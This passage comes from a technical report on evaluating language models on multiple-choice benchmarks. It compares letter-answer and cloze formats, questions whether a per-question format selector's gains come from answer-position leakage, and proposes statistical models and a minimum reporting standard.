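The rules lowered scores compared with using each model's better format for the whole benchmark. Average accuracy fell by 17.0 points on OpenBookQA, 7.9 on MMLU and 6.2 on PIQA. All 22 models did worse on OpenBookQA, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 85.0% to 61.0%.

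A rough calculation suggests that the selector sent about 57% of OpenBookQA questions to cloze. The average format gap there is 29.6 points, so sending that share to cloze would account for the 17.0-point loss if those questions had typical gaps. This is plausible because many OpenBookQA items are unfinished sentences, such as the one about standing miles away from Mount Rushmore. Although these items look like continuations, models apparently do much better on them when they see the options and answer by letter.

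This result counts against the idea that a question's visible structure determines the better format. When models answer by letter, they do badly on unfinished sentences in HellaSwag but well on those in OpenBookQA. Lee and colleagues conclude that the relevant features are either not obvious to people or too subtle for such rules. They suggest that a model may do better with the format in which similar tasks appeared in its training data. The better format would then depend on the training data as well as the task, which fits poorly with their claim that the pattern holds across models.

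The choice of normalisation probably made the loss on OpenBookQA larger, because per-token normalisation does worse than PMI there. Even with PMI, using the cloze format would have lowered accuracy for most of these models, which score much higher when they answer by letter.

### Labels based on the model's own results

Lee and colleagues next took the labels from the models themselves. They ran a model on the training questions in both formats and applied this rule to each question:

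1. If the model is wrong in both formats, the question gets no label.
2. If the model is right in only one format, that format becomes the label, as long as the right answer also has a higher probability there than in the other format.
3. If the model is right in both, the label is the format in which its first choice has the larger lead in probability over its second choice. The two leads must differ by at least 0.2, or the question gets no label.

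Suppose a model gives the correct answer, iron, a probability of 0.50 and magma 0.30 when it answers by letter, and 0.75 and 0.15 in the cloze format. It is right in both formats, but iron's lead is 0.2 by letter and 0.6 in cloze. The cloze lead is larger by 0.4, so the question gets the cloze label.

The rule needs the answer key only for the training questions. Lee and colleagues trained one selector for each model on that model's own labels. They also trained a shared selector on the majority vote of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B-Base.

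The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with using each model's better format for the whole benchmark. The last column is for selectors trained on each model's own labels. The training data did not include Social IQA.

| Benchmark | Labels from grammar rules | Labels from the model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | −3.5 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.3 | +0.7 |
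| MMLU | −7.9 | −1.2 |
| OpenBookQA | −17.0 | +0.7 |
| HellaSwag | −0.3 | +5.7 |
| WinoGrande | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| PIQA | −6.2 | +7.4 |
| Social IQA | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Individual models gained much more. With its own selector, Llama 3.2 1B gained 9.0 points on HellaSwag and 11.7 on PIQA. Lee and colleagues take the gains as evidence that many continuation questions suit the letter format, and that evaluators who use one format for every question often underestimate what models can do.

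The large gains are all on the three benchmarks where many models score near chance when they answer by letter. This is odd, because sending a model more questions in that format shouldn't help much if its letter answers are little better than guesses.

### How good could a selector be?

A perfect selector would pick a successful format whenever there was one, so the model would lose a point only when both formats failed. If failures in the two formats are independent, its score would be

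L + (1 − L) × C

where L is the letter accuracy and C the cloze accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B scores 25.1% by letter and 62.7% by cloze on HellaSwag, which gives a ceiling of 0.251 + 0.749 × 0.627, or 72.1%. With its selector, the model scored 71.8%.

Lee and colleagues don't make this comparison. The table below applies the same formula to their HellaSwag scores for eight of the models.

| HellaSwag | Letter | Cloze | Ceiling | With selector | Shortfall |
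|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.1 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B Base | 25.2 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.9 | 77.2 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 53.5 | 81.2 | 91.3 | 78.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.1 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 76.1 | 11.4 |
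| Mistral Small 24B Instruct | 86.3 | 80.7 | 97.4 | 87.2 | 10.2 |

Eleven of the 22 models score below 27% on HellaSwag when answering by letter, and with a selector all 11 come within 1.1 points of the ceiling. The seven models that score above 34% by letter fall 2.7 to 12.4 points short. Part of their shortfall is expected, because a model that can use both formats tends to fail on the same hard questions in each, which lowers the true ceiling. But the nearly perfect selectors for models that seem to be guessing by letter need an explanation.

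Llama 3.2 1B is a similar case on PIQA, scoring 49.1% by letter, where chance is 50%, and 76.7% by cloze. If failures in the two formats were independent, a perfect selector would score 88.1%. The reported score with the selector is 88.4%. The excess of 0.3 points is about five questions and could easily arise because the failures were not exactly independent.

Such scores would be very hard to reach with a selector that saw only the question and the options. If a model guesses when it answers by letter, it has about a one in four chance of getting a question right that it gets wrong by cloze. To gain 9 points on HellaSwag, the selector would have to send about 36 of every 100 questions to letters, all of them questions that Llama 3.2 1B gets wrong by cloze. The model gets only about 37 of every 100 wrong by cloze, so the selector would need to identify nearly all of these and almost never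 send a question to letters that cloze would have got right.

### What the position of the answer would give away

The paper lists the question, the options and "the index of the answer", which would be the position of the correct option, as inputs to the selector. If a model always answers with the same letter, a selector given this position can predict when the model will be right.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, with 25 right answers at each letter, and a model always answers A in the letter format, so it gets 25 right. In the cloze format, suppose it gets 60% right regardless of the answer's position. A selector with access to the answer's position can send the 25 questions with answers at A to the letter format, where the model gets all of them right, and the other 75 to cloze, where it gets 45 right. The total is 70%, compared with 60% for cloze alone. The 10-point gain comes from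 the model's fixed habit of answering A, not from any additional knowledge.

The labelling rule could teach the selector to do this, because the position of the answer is a strong clue to the label. For the same model, a question that fails by cloze can get a letter label if its answer is at A, but a question with its answer anywhere else can only get a cloze label.

Lee and colleagues don't report how often each model chose each letter, but the scores suggest that eight of the 22 models nearly always chose the same one. These eight score between 25.07% and 25.28% by letter on HellaSwag. With 10,042 questions, scores from random guessing would typically vary by about 0.4 points either way, so eight results this close together would be surprising. Models that nearly always chose the same letter would be expected to get nearly the same score.

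In machine learning, this kind of error is called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found it in 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. One of their categories is the use of information that wouldn't legitimately be available when making the prediction, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A format selector that used the position of the right answer would have the same problem.

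Leakage would also explain several other results. For example, the selector trained on labels from three other models gives Llama 3.2 1B the same scores as its own selector, 71.8% on HellaSwag and 88.4% on PIQA. Lee and colleagues see such results as a sign that models share format preferences. But the shared selector had no information about which questions Llama 3.2 1B fails in the cloze format. It would hardly need any if the models tended to pick the same letter and the selector had access to the positions of the right answers.

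The oddest result is on WinoGrande, where Qwen3-0.6B-Base scores 40.0% with the shared selector, even though there are only two options and the model scores 50.7% by letter and 55.7% by cloze. A selector that ignored the answers would be expected to score between the two formats, so this one must have picked the wrong format much more often than the right one when only one was right. This could happen if the three models that supplied the labels mostly favoured one letter and Qwen3-0.6B-Base favoured the other. The selector would then send questions to the letter format when this model was likely to get them wrong.

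(The WinoGrande results have another problem. The gain reported for Mistral 7B implies that its better format scored 71.6%, but the appendix gives 67.4% for cloze and 53.5% for letters. The benchmark's average gain of 7.0 points is therefore uncertain.)

The small changes on the question benchmarks are also consistent with leakage. Models that can answer by letter choose based on the content of the options, so the position of the right answer does little to predict whether they will succeed. The position also wouldn't help a selector trained on grammar rules, because those labels depend only on wording. Leakage could therefore produce the contrast between the two kinds of label even if models had no hidden format preferences.

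The listed input and the near-perfect scores suggest that the selector saw the answer's position during testing, but they don't prove it. The phrase might be a slip, and another part of the paper describes the selector's input simply as the raw text of each question. The paper still appears to be in its first version, from January 2026, and there seems to be no public code, correction or reply that would settle the matter. Until someone repeats the experiment without the answer's position, the large gains are weak evidence that a single format had missed some of the models' ability.

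### Checking a selector

Removing the answer's position from the input is the obvious first step, but it may not be enough, because a good classifier could work out the right answer and learn to choose the letter format when that answer is at A. The language model would then benefit from the classifier's knowledge through the choice of format, and the score would partly measure how well DeBERTaV3 can answer the questions.

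An evaluator can prevent this by averaging the letter results over the four rotations of the options, after the selector has chosen a format. A model that always answered A would then get 25% on whichever questions the selector assigned to the letter format. Any remaining gain would have to come from questions that the model answers better by letter.

Models that can use both formats are the best place to look for such gains. Their reported results are modest, even if leakage contributed to them. On HellaSwag, Mistral Small 24B Instruct gained 0.9 points over its letter score, while Mistral 7B Instruct lost 2.3 points against its cloze score. The average gain on OpenBookQA was 0.7 points, or between three and four questions out of 500. Social IQA provides little evidence because the selectors barely changed the scores there.

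Some independent evidence suggests that models have predictable preferences among prompts. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) described several multiple-choice layouts to models that read both images and text, and asked each model which it would do best with. Without using an answer key, all but one of the models chose similar or identical layouts, and the chosen layouts did better than random picks. But the layouts differed in details such as labels and separators, so the result doesn't show that a model can predict whether letters or cloze will suit it. The paper also warns that evaluators still need to control for format effects.

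### What a choice per question can measure

Even a selector that passed these checks would change what the score measures. If each model has its own selector, two models may answer the same question in different formats, and their scores may differ partly because one selector is better than the other. The best-of-formats rule has the same problem between models, but here it also arises within a benchmark.

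A shared selector avoids that problem if it gives every model the same format on the same question. It might use letters for "none of the above" questions and cloze for WinoGrande sentences, and evaluators could publish its choices as part of the benchmark for anyone to check. But models differ in which format they do better with, so a shared choice would still favour some of them. With five demonstrations, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-14B do better with opposite formats on all eight benchmarks, so they could not both get their better format.

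A company that only wants accurate answers could still use a separate selector for each model, but it should count the selector as part of the system it is testing. A gain on new questions would be real, but it wouldn't show that the language model had more knowledge than its ordinary scores suggest.

Adding one demonstration to the prompt is a simpler way than using a selector to find ability that a prompt without demonstrations misses, and it sometimes works better. The evaluator doesn't need to train a second model or choose a format for each question. On HellaSwag, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% with its selector and 84.5% by letter with a single demonstration. Mistral Small 24B Instruct scored 87.2% with its selector and 93.2% with the demonstration.

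## Measuring and modelling the effect of format

An evaluator who follows OLMES has already run both formats, so comparing the two runs question by question would take almost no extra computation. A few more runs can help explain a format gap, and a statistical model can combine results from many models and benchmarks.

### Both scores side by side

The table shows two base models that Lee and colleagues tested on HellaSwag with five demonstrations. The differences come from the unrounded scores.

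| Model | Letter | Cloze | Format gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 85.2 | 76.5 | +8.7 | 85.2 (letter) |
| Mistral 7B | 43.8 | 79.8 | −36.0 | 79.8 (cloze) |
| Difference | +41.5 | −3.3 | 44.7 | +5.5 |

The best-of-formats rule gives Qwen a lead of 5.5 points. With all four scores, readers can see that Qwen leads by 41.5 points when both models answer by letter and trails by 3.3 when both answer by cloze. The model-by-format interaction is 44.7 points, about eight times the reported lead. Chance can't explain the interaction, because its standard error with 10,042 questions is probably below one point.

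Some developers already publish results in both formats, though not always with equal prominence. In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) test their 1.6-billion-parameter Arabic model on ArabicMMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions. Their main table contains only cloze scores. The chat version of their model has the highest score in it, 45.5%, ahead of several models with 13 billion parameters, while two versions of Qwen2-1.5B score below 31%. But in a separate chart of letter scores, Qwen2-1.5B ranks first among the small models and the Arabic chat model second.

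Alyafeai and colleagues prefer cloze because letter scores can change with the order of the options or the choice of labels. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a main format, and readers can still see from the chart that the models' ranking depends on the format. A second chart shows each model's cloze score minus its letter score, so a positive bar corresponds to a negative format gap as defined in this report. Papers that report a gap need to state which score they subtract from which.

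### Which questions each format gets right

Two accuracy figures don't determine how far the formats agree. Qwen3-8B-Base's HellaSwag scores are compatible with both of these extremes, given as percentages of all questions:

| Result | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| Right by letter only | 8.7 | 23.5 |
| Right by cloze only | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Wrong in both | 14.8 | 0.0 |

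In the first column, the model gets every question right by letter that it gets right by cloze. In the second, it gets every question right in at least one format. The actual overlap must lie between these two extremes, and an evaluator who has kept the answers to each question can find it by counting.

The table also gives the precision of the format gap. Write b for the share of questions that only the letter format gets right, c for the share that only cloze gets right, and n for the number of questions. Then:

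format gap = b − c

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

For a random sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.9 points in the first column above and 1.9 in the second. An evaluator with only the two accuracies would have to guess which one applies.

The same approach works for two models. For each question, score every answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then compute

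(letter − cloze for model A) − (letter − cloze for model B)

The average of these values over all questions is the model-by-format interaction, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Ai2's olmo-eval already matches two checkpoints question by question, so evaluators would mainly need to match formats the same way.

Results by question can also test explanations. Borchmann argued that some ARC questions are unanswerable without their options. If so, those questions should be overrepresented in the letter-only group. A developer could check this by comparing the group with the labels Borchmann collected from GPT-4o.

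Some questions fall into their cells by chance, however. A model that guesses among four letters will correctly answer about a quarter of the questions it failed in the cloze format. The letter format doesn't suit those questions better, and the model would get a different set right on a second attempt with the options in another order.

### Splitting the gap with the hybrid format

The hybrid format can serve as a halfway point between cloze and letters:

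letter − cloze = (letter − hybrid) + (hybrid − cloze)

In the first bracket, both runs list the same options in the prompt, but one scores the label and the other scores the answer's text. In the second bracket, both runs score the text, but only the hybrid run lists the options in the prompt.

Three invented models show how the split can separate gaps that look alike:

| Model | Letter | Hybrid | Cloze | Letter − hybrid | Hybrid − cloze | Format gap |
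|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75 | 73 | 55 | +2 | +18 | +20 |
| Y | 75 | 57 | 55 | +18 | +2 | +20 |
| Z | 26 | 44 | 50 | −18 | −6 | −24 |

Almost all of Model X's gain comes from seeing the options. Model Y gains little from seeing the options until the evaluator stops scoring the answer text. Model Z benefits somewhat from seeing the options, but its score drops sharply when it has to answer with a letter.

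Mistral 7B's gap of −36.0 on HellaSwag could come from either bracket. A hybrid score near 80% would mean that the model can judge endings in a list but fails to turn its judgement into a letter. A hybrid score near 44% would mean that presenting the endings as a list causes the drop. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the same model scores 78.6% by letter on ARC-Challenge with five demonstrations. It can therefore use letters in general, which makes the second result somewhat more likely, but this is a guess because they didn't run the hybrid format.

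Each bracket still combines several effects. The difference between letter and hybrid includes symbol binding, any preference for certain letters, and whatever distortion remains in scoring text. The difference between hybrid and cloze includes the removal of surface form competition, the chance to rule out wrong options, and clues in the options. It also includes the effect of wording such as "which of the following", which makes sense only when the options are shown.

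Adding a fourth format can't completely separate these effects. The natural choice would be to leave the options out of the prompt and score the letters, but the letters don't refer to anything without the options. Evaluators therefore can't check whether scoring letters would have the same effect with and without the options listed.

In the hybrid run, each demonstration should end with the answer text, such as "iron", instead of the letter used in a letter prompt, such as "B". The two prompts are therefore identical only when there are no demonstrations. An evaluator who uses five demonstrations should keep the same questions and option lists in both prompts and change only the final answers.

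The other is length normalisation, which favours long options because the later tokens of a listed option are nearly certain. Suppose a five-character option has a log-probability of −2 and a thirty-character option has −3. The short one wins without normalisation, but dividing by the number of characters gives −0.4 and −0.1, so the long one wins. Evaluators could publish the hybrid score with and without the normalisation they use for cloze, so readers can see how much the second bracket depends on it.

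### Further runs that narrow the explanation

The most useful addition is to average the letter results over the four rotations of the options. Cloze scores need no rotation, but the evaluator should rotate the options in the hybrid prompts too, because a model can also favour a position in the list.

To test specifically whether a model has trouble with the labels, an evaluator can replace A to D with 1 to 4, or with unusual letters, while leaving the options in place. If the letter score falls and the hybrid score doesn't, the problem is probably the labels and not the content. Even capable models are likely to score somewhat lower with unusual letters, so numbers are the fairer test.

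The number of demonstrations is another thing to vary. This is how the comparison between Qwen3-8B-Base and Mistral 7B on HellaSwag changes with their number in Lee and colleagues' results:

| Demonstrations | Qwen's gap | Mistral's gap | Interaction | Qwen's lead in higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −46.6 | −53.3 | 6.7 | −2.8 |
| 1 | +8.1 | −40.4 | 48.5 | +5.7 |
| 2 | +9.0 | −32.5 | 41.5 | +6.4 |
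| 5 | +8.7 | −36.0 | 44.7 | +5.5 |
| 10 | +8.7 | −36.6 | 45.4 | +5.4 |

A single demonstration reverses the order of the two models under the best-of-formats rule. In the first row, both models score close to chance when answering by letter, so their gaps mainly reflect their cloze scores. The small interaction in that row therefore doesn't mean that the models handle formats alike.

The last control is to give every model the same practice with the format before testing it, as Bunn and colleagues did with checkpoints. Mistral 7B would be a good candidate. On HellaSwag with five demonstrations, its instruction-tuned version scores 70.1% by letter, 26.3 points more than the base model. By cloze, it scores only 2.1 points more than the base model. This suggests that training can remove much of the base model's gap between letter and cloze scores without teaching it much about how stories continue,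 although instruction tuning isn't the same as controlled practice with lettered options.

Two versions of one model can also differ in how much practice they have had with a format, which a table of scores doesn't show. Alyafeai and colleagues tuned their chat model partly on synthetic dialogues that contained multiple-choice questions. If the gap in scores between formats differs between their base and chat models, that practice could be the reason.

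### A statistical model of each answer

Tables become hard to read with dozens of models and ten benchmarks. A statistical model can summarise them by estimating the probability that a given language model answers a given question correctly in a given format. One suitable form is:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) × 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = A(model) − D(question) + x × [F + M(model) + B(benchmark)]

Here x is +½ for the letter format and −½ for cloze, so the bracketed term is the full difference between the formats. M and B average zero. The quantity η is on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of knowing the answer, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%.

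| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| A(model) | The model's overall level, midway between formats | Several models on the same questions |
| D(question) | The difficulty of the question | Several models' answers to it |
| F | The average effect of letters compared with cloze | The same questions in both formats |
| M(model) | How far this model's format effect departs from the average | Both formats for this model |
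| B(benchmark) | How far this benchmark's format effect departs from the average | Both formats on several benchmarks |
| c | The floor for guessing | The number of options, fixed in advance |

M is hard to estimate well from a table that contains only the higher scores. The table shows each model's score in only one format per benchmark, so a model that benefits from the letter format looks the same as one that happens to be strong on the benchmarks where it has a letter score.

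The HellaSwag example shows how the terms work. With four options, c is 0.25. Mistral's 43.8% by letter is 18.8 points above the floor, which is 25.0% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. The log-odds of 25.0% are −1.10. Doing the same for the other scores, and treating all questions as equally hard, gives:

| Model | Letter | Cloze | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.41 | 0.79 | +0.62 |
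| Mistral 7B | −1.10 | 1.00 | −2.09 |

The average format effect F is −0.74. M is +1.36 for Qwen and −1.36 for Mistral, and the interaction is 2.71. The overall levels A are 1.10 and −0.05. These four estimates reproduce the four scores exactly, so they summarise the data without testing anything. B is left out because it cannot be distinguished from F with a single benchmark.

The log-odds scale changes what counts as an interaction. Ignoring the floor, a format effect of 1 in log-odds raises one model from 50% to 73% but another from 95% to only 98%. The gains differ by about 20 points, even though the effect in log-odds is the same. An interaction measured in points can therefore come partly from one model being close to the ceiling. This can't fully explain the interaction for Qwen and Mistral, because their order reverses between formats, and stretching the scale doesn't change which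 model scores higher in each format.

The result also depends on the floor, c. Setting c to zero reduces the interaction in the example from 2.71 to 2.20. A floor of 25% is also an approximation. A model that always answers A is right only when the correct option is in that position, and a cloze score can fall below chance when the wrong options are common phrases. Averaging over rotations of the options corrects for the effect of position but not for the effect of common phrases.

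Models at the floor are a more serious problem. If a model scores 25% by letter, its η could be −3 or −30, since both give almost the same accuracy. The data then show that the letter format works very badly for this model, but not how badly. In such cases, it would be better to report a bound on M than a precise estimate.

A single M for each model may also be too simple. On ARC-Challenge with five demonstrations, the format gap is +29.1 points for Mistral 7B and +29.3 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Even in log-odds, the interaction there is only about 0.6, compared with 2.7 on HellaSwag, so no single pair of M values can fit both benchmarks. The statistical model therefore needs another term for combinations of model, benchmark and format, and probably one for models that are unusually strong on a benchmark in either format, such as OLMo-7B-0424 on CommonsenseQA.

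With this many terms, estimates for small benchmarks become noisy. Statisticians usually handle this with partial pooling, which treats the values of a term as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution. Extreme values that rest on little data then move toward the average. The estimated spread is also useful because it measures how much models typically differ in their response to format.

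### How much of a ranking depends on the format

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, starts from that spread. It estimates how well a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method for language models that grade language learners' replies. The researcher first estimates how much each source adds to the variation in scores, then uses these estimates to project how dependable the average score would be with more prompts, models or runs.

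*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the method to benchmarks on which language models act as judges, and treats the systems under test as the things to be measured. One of its findings carries over directly. When judges disagree about which system is better, adding questions doesn't reduce the resulting error, and only adding judges does. With formats in place of judges, the error variance in comparing models is:

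V(model × question)/q + V(model × format)/f + V(remainder)/(q × f)

where q is the number of questions and f the number of formats. The middle term doesn't contain q, so a benchmark with a million questions would leave it unchanged.

Lee and colleagues' published scores allow a rough calculation. On HellaSwag with five demonstrations, the 22 format gaps have a variance of 288 squared points (a standard deviation of 17 points). Each gap is the difference between two scores, so the variance of the interaction between model and format is half of that, or 144. The models' averages over the two formats have a variance of 190. This includes half of the interaction variance, or 72, and subtracting it leaves 118 for differences between models that hold across formats.

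| Benchmark | Variance between models | Model-by-format variance | Consistent share, one format | Consistent share, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90 | 18 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 118 | 144 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The consistent share is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error due to format. On MMLU, most of the variation between models in one format carries over to the other. On HellaSwag, less than half does, even though the benchmark has over 10,000 questions, which keeps the standard error from sampling to at most about half a point per score. A HellaSwag ranking from a single format is therefore largely specific to that format.

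These figures describe 22 related models, half of them tuned versions of the other half, and a different set could give different shares. The MMLU result also depends heavily on Llama 3.2 1B, the only model with a negative gap there, which accounts for about 60% of the variation in gaps.

Generalizability theory usually treats conditions as a sample from a larger population. This makes sense for prompt wordings, since anyone can write hundreds, but letters and cloze are better seen as two specific conditions that an evaluator chose on purpose. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* draws the same distinction for models, which the researcher can treat either as a sample or as a fixed set. If we treat the two formats as a fixed set, the shares above describe only those formats and don't predict results for a third.

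*Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs because random variation can't be separated from a real effect of a particular combination of system, question and judge with only one. Repeating a letter or cloze test helps little, because the probabilities stay the same apart from tiny hardware differences, which Gu and colleagues note can flip very close choices. The evaluator has to vary something between runs, such as the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues drew five random sets of demonstrations but published only the averages.

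### Methods that treat the prompt as a source of variation

Several research groups have built tools to measure how results vary between prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, which searches over plausible prompt layouts and estimates the range from the worst accuracy to the best. The layouts differ in details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. For Llama 2 13B, the researchers found differences of up to 76 points. "Format" in the tool's name refers to the layout of the prompt, so the range doesn't show how accuracy changes when an evaluator switches from letters to cloze.

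Reporting a range is better than reporting the maximum. But a range over two formats shows only the size of the gap between them, not which format scored higher, so reporting both scores would be more useful to readers.

PromptEval, from *Efficient Multi-Prompt Evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the statistical model above. It models how good each prompt template is and how hard each question is, so it can estimate performance over many templates without running every question with every template. On MMLU, it could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. The templates vary the text around the question. In principle, evaluators could add the answer format as a property of each template, but they would also need an interaction between format and question, because removing the options changes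 some questions, such as "which of these is a metal?", more than others.

DOVE, introduced by Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), is a dataset of more than 250 million model outputs. The prompts vary in several ways at once, including the wording of instructions, the labels and order of the options, the separators and the demonstrations. Researchers can therefore study combinations of changes that earlier work tested one at a time. Of these three projects, DOVE is the most relevant to the letter format, since labels and order matter only when the model sees a list of options. It doesn't include the cloze results needed to measure a format gap.

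*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models with partial pooling. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning rate because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two rates. Pooling letter and cloze results would likewise give more weight to the format with more questions.

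Their third example is structured nearly as a study of formats would need to be. Four models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that call for tools and several steps, two of them at different levels of reasoning effort. The statistical model lets the effect of reasoning effort differ between language models. Replacing effort with format would make this a model-by-format term. Luettgau and colleagues mention prompts as another possible source of variation, but their worked examples don't include the answer format.

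They treat two models as equivalent if the interval around one estimate lies wholly inside the interval around the other. This rule is less suitable here because, with little data, a wide interval can easily contain a narrow one even when the models differ. For formats, it is safer to compute an interval for the gap or the interaction itself and check whether it excludes differences large enough to matter.

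*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later paper, supports the general approach. It compared hierarchical models with simple confidence intervals and two resampling methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of questions gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between language models. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the better resampling method.

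The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has fitted similar statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. One set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but answered individual questions more consistently on one task than on the other. Repeating a question in another format would add another kind of inconsistency, which NIST's summary doesn't cover.

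*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) argues that the choice of prompt, including its interaction with the model, accounts for little of the variation compared with other sources. It compares a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents. The claim could well be true of those three strategies without being true of answer-letter and cloze formats, so evaluators have to measure the effect for the conditions they use.

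### Cost, closed models and the wish for one number

Gu and colleagues decided against rotating the options partly because of the extra computation. For the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, the letter format needs one pass per question, and the three other rotations would add about 3,500 passes. A hybrid run needs about 4,700 answer scores, roughly as many as a cloze run without PMI. The extra computation is significant for a team that tests hundreds of checkpoints.

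Testing a random subset of questions takes less compute. With 300 questions, and two formats whose results differ on a quarter of them, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points. That is small enough to detect a component of 15 points but not one of 3. Gu and colleagues limit large benchmarks to 1,000 questions because other sources of variation, such as the layout of the prompt, would usually outweigh the gain from using more. The same reasoning supports using some of the compute to test another format instead of more questions.

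Evaluators can't use the cloze and hybrid formats, as defined here, with services that don't reveal probabilities. They can still ask a model to write a letter, to write out the text of a listed option, or to answer without seeing the options. The differences between the three scores give a similar split. But moving from the second task to the third involves more than hiding the list, because the model has to produce an answer instead of having four candidates ranked, and someone has to grade it. So the results shouldn't be reported in the same column as format gaps from base models.

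Some readers need a single score, for instance to choose between 40 models on a leaderboard. An evaluator can provide one by fixing the format in advance, using it for every model and naming it in the label. The evaluator can also average the letter and cloze scores, but should report the separate scores beside the average. For Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, the average would be 61.8%, which is far from its score in either format.

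A more basic objection is that statistical models describe effects without explaining them. An estimate of −1.36 for Mistral's response to letters doesn't show whether Mistral misreads the endings or fails to name the right label. Lee and colleagues' complaint about the best-of-formats rule applies here too. A researcher could still use the estimate to decide where to look, which would be Mistral on HellaSwag rather than on ARC-Challenge, where its gap is ordinary. Explaining the effect would then require the hybrid run and the rotations.

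### A minimum report

An evaluator who has run both formats can provide the following without any further runs:

1. The exact prompt in each format, including whether it lists the options, and what the evaluator scores.
2. The normalisation for every cloze score.
3. The number of demonstrations, how the evaluator chose them, and whether the results average over several sets.
4. The letter score, the cloze score and the chance level for every model and benchmark, including scores near chance.
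5. The format gap, calculated as letter minus cloze, with its standard error.
6. The number of questions that each model gets right in both formats, by letter only, by cloze only and in neither, or a file with the result for every question.
7. The format behind any headline score, and whether the evaluator chose it before or after seeing the results.

Anyone who also explains a gap should add the hybrid score and the results with rotated options, at least on a subset. Anyone who fits a statistical model should list its terms, the guessing floor, and the models that score too close to that floor for a reliable estimate.
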